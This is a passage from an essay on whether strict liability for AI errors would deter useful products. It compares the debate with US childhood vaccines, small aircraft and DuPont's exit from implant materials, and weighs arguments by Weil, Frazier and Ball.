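Liability rules can also become too lax, so that firms make only token checks and third parties bear risks without compensation. If a court accepts a token check that costs $5, the firm produces nearly all its drafts, third parties bear $200 on each, and the net loss is about $2,500 a year. In this example, token checking is about as bad as a ban, though it would be better than a ban if the drafts were worth more on average.

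A hospital that loses access to an AI product can complain, but a patient may never learn that an AI made a mistake. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected reports of problems with 100 types of medical device in a database that it did not disclose. Galasso and Luo found evidence that whether the public could see such reports substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. If nobody publishes AI errors, even a strict rule may produce few claims.

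### Childhood vaccines before 1986

American vaccines in the early 1980s are the best-known example of liability driving out a useful product. Parents sued over injuries they attributed to the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes the public health official Alan Hinman's calculation that the suits filed in 1984 claimed $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's DTP sales. At $2.80 a dose, that was more than $56 in claims for each dose sold.

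The price rose much less than that. The manufacturer Lederle charged as much as $11.40 a dose in 1986, according to the Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication. But several companies left the market. By the end of 1985, only one was still making pertussis vaccine in the United States, according to a North Dakota State University handout, *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025).

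Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which created a federal programme to compensate injured children. Lederle later cut its price to $5.41. A federal tax of $4.56 brought the total to $9.97, still below the 1986 price. The company attributed the cuts to the new programme and the decline in lawsuits. Philipson, Sun and Goldman found that vaccine prices rose quickly as lawsuits increased and fell after the programme began. They found no evidence that vaccines became less safe.

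Lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the companies' withdrawal, which NDSU's account also attributes to low profit margins. The amounts people claim in court are a poor guide to what they eventually receive, and the National Academies' *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) noted that few people had tried to measure the liability problem. Lederle also had an interest in praising a programme that protected it from lawsuits.

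Even so, the case fits the test for a de facto ban. Vaccinated children protect others from infection, so the buyer receives only part of the benefit, and manufacturers had trouble getting insurance. After the reform, the price of the vaccine still included a charge for injuries, because the $4.56 tax pays for compensation. Manufacturers could accept a charge of known size, so the uncertainty and cost of the lawsuits seem to have done more damage than having to compensate victims.

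### Small aircraft before 1994

Liability's role in the decline of small aircraft manufacturing is less clear. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 private and business aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed liability costs. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production.

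But most of the fall had happened by 1983, during a recession with very high interest rates. Small aircraft also last for decades, so new ones had to compete with a large stock of used ones. In 2000, six years after the act, annual shipments were still below 3,000. Lawsuits may have helped push Cessna out of the market, but they cannot explain most of the decline.

Liability may not have added much safety either. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the case for product liability is weak for many products because customers and regulators already push manufacturers to make them safe. For small aircraft, they point to strict federal standards, an official investigation of every civil accident, and evidence that regulation helped reduce accidents. They accept that market pressure can fail when harm is infrequent, hard to trace to its source, or slow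 to appear. Many AI errors are like this, and nobody investigates each one the way officials investigate aircraft accidents.

### Medical implants in the 1990s

The best measurements come from *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), a study of what happened after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. The company faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or over $60,000 a lawsuit.

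DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and others followed. About 60% of suppliers surveyed said they were unwilling to supply implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those had caused the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. They also fell relative to patents by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the shortage of materials caused the decline, not a general loss of demand for implants.

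A simple model shows why suppliers left. Suppose a material costs nothing to make, and the values that customers in a small market place on a unit are spread evenly between $0 and $1. If the expected liability cost per unit is l, the supplier's most profitable price is (1 + l)/2. With no liability, it charges 50 cents and sells to half the customers. If l is 50 cents, it charges 75 cents and sells to a quarter. If l is more than $1, no customer will pay enough to cover it, and the supplier leaves that market. The supplier's larger markets still justify its own research, and Galasso and Luo found no significant effect on patents for polymers.

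Congress exempted material suppliers from liability in 1998 unless they also helped design or make the implants. Implant patents recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at at least $4.1 billion a year, but did not subtract the harm those devices might have done.

They suggest that something similar could happen in AI, where harms are hard to predict and large claims would bankrupt many small firms. A developer that earns a few cents when a medical start-up uses its model is in much the same position as DuPont, with two differences. DuPont spent its money defending claims that it won, not paying for errors it had caused. And an AI developer can reduce errors by improving its system, while a supplier of raw polymer could not. An exemption like the one in 1998 would remove the developer's reason to make improvements that users cannot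 see.

Other studies have found less damage. Galasso and Luo's 2024 study followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. When a company faced a wave of lawsuits over one type of device, it became about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to introduce a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after they ended. The decline did not spread to other types of device, the companies' patenting did not slow, and the devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer.

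Liability can also encourage innovation. Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. In another study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to want safer devices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews this literature and concludes that more liability can raise or lower innovation, and sometimes has little or no effect on safety.

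### Weil and his critics

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. He argues that liability would slow AI down only when the expected damages begin to rival the benefits, and that society should want developers to be cautious at that point. Wentworth reasons the same way, and both arguments assume that damages match the harm and that developers and their customers receive most of the benefit.

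Wentworth thinks punitive damages turn liability back into a ban, but Weil wants them when a small accident reveals a risk of a catastrophe too large for any company or insurer to pay for. If there were 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, the damages for each accident could include a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. These awards would exceed the victims' losses but not the total risk the developer had created. However, a court would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and a large overestimate could end worthwhile uses of the AI.

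Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, has argued for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. According to Weil's reply, Frazier argues that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage, that norms for AI are still forming, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium in 2025, but the Senate removed it from the bill.

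Weil answers that under a strict rule, a developer has the same task in every state, which is to make the system safe enough to justify the damages. The rule doesn't list required precautions, so there are none to differ between states. This is a good reply to the worry about compliance, but the amount a developer owes would still vary, because states differ in how they calculate damages and divide them between defendants. Weil also thinks the lack of expertise favours liability, since liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know their systems best. Frazier's point about small developers is stronger. Damages grow with the harm a company does, but the cost of defending even one lawsuit can ruin a start-up.

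Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, fears that tort liability could end software's rapid progress. He points out that Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media all developed with some protection from lawsuits. These examples show that protected industries can flourish, but they don't show that liability would have stopped them. Protection also doesn't guarantee success. Weil says that Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957, and that the cap and the safety regulations that came with it have almost entirely stifled nuclear power.

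Ball thinks relying on software's current protection from liability is the riskiest course for developers. He suggests instead protecting companies that submit to a regulator or follow industry standards, or letting AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use in return for protection from tort claims. A developer might promise a florist generous cover for errors and offer a hospital much less. For parties who understand the risks, this would avoid many of the problems of a single price. A hospital could pay more for a system whose developer covered more of its errors, instead of losing access.

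A reader of Ball's essay objected that the hardest cases involve an injured person who has no contract with anyone. Ball would allow the contracts to include compensation for such people, but neither the firm nor the developer has a reason to make it generous. If they agreed to pay third parties $1,000 for a $10,000 error, both would save money, and the firm would treat an unchecked draft as costing $20 instead of $200. Lawmakers would therefore have to set a minimum payment, as Ball suggests they could. If they set it at the full loss, his system would become a form of strict liability with lower legal costs.
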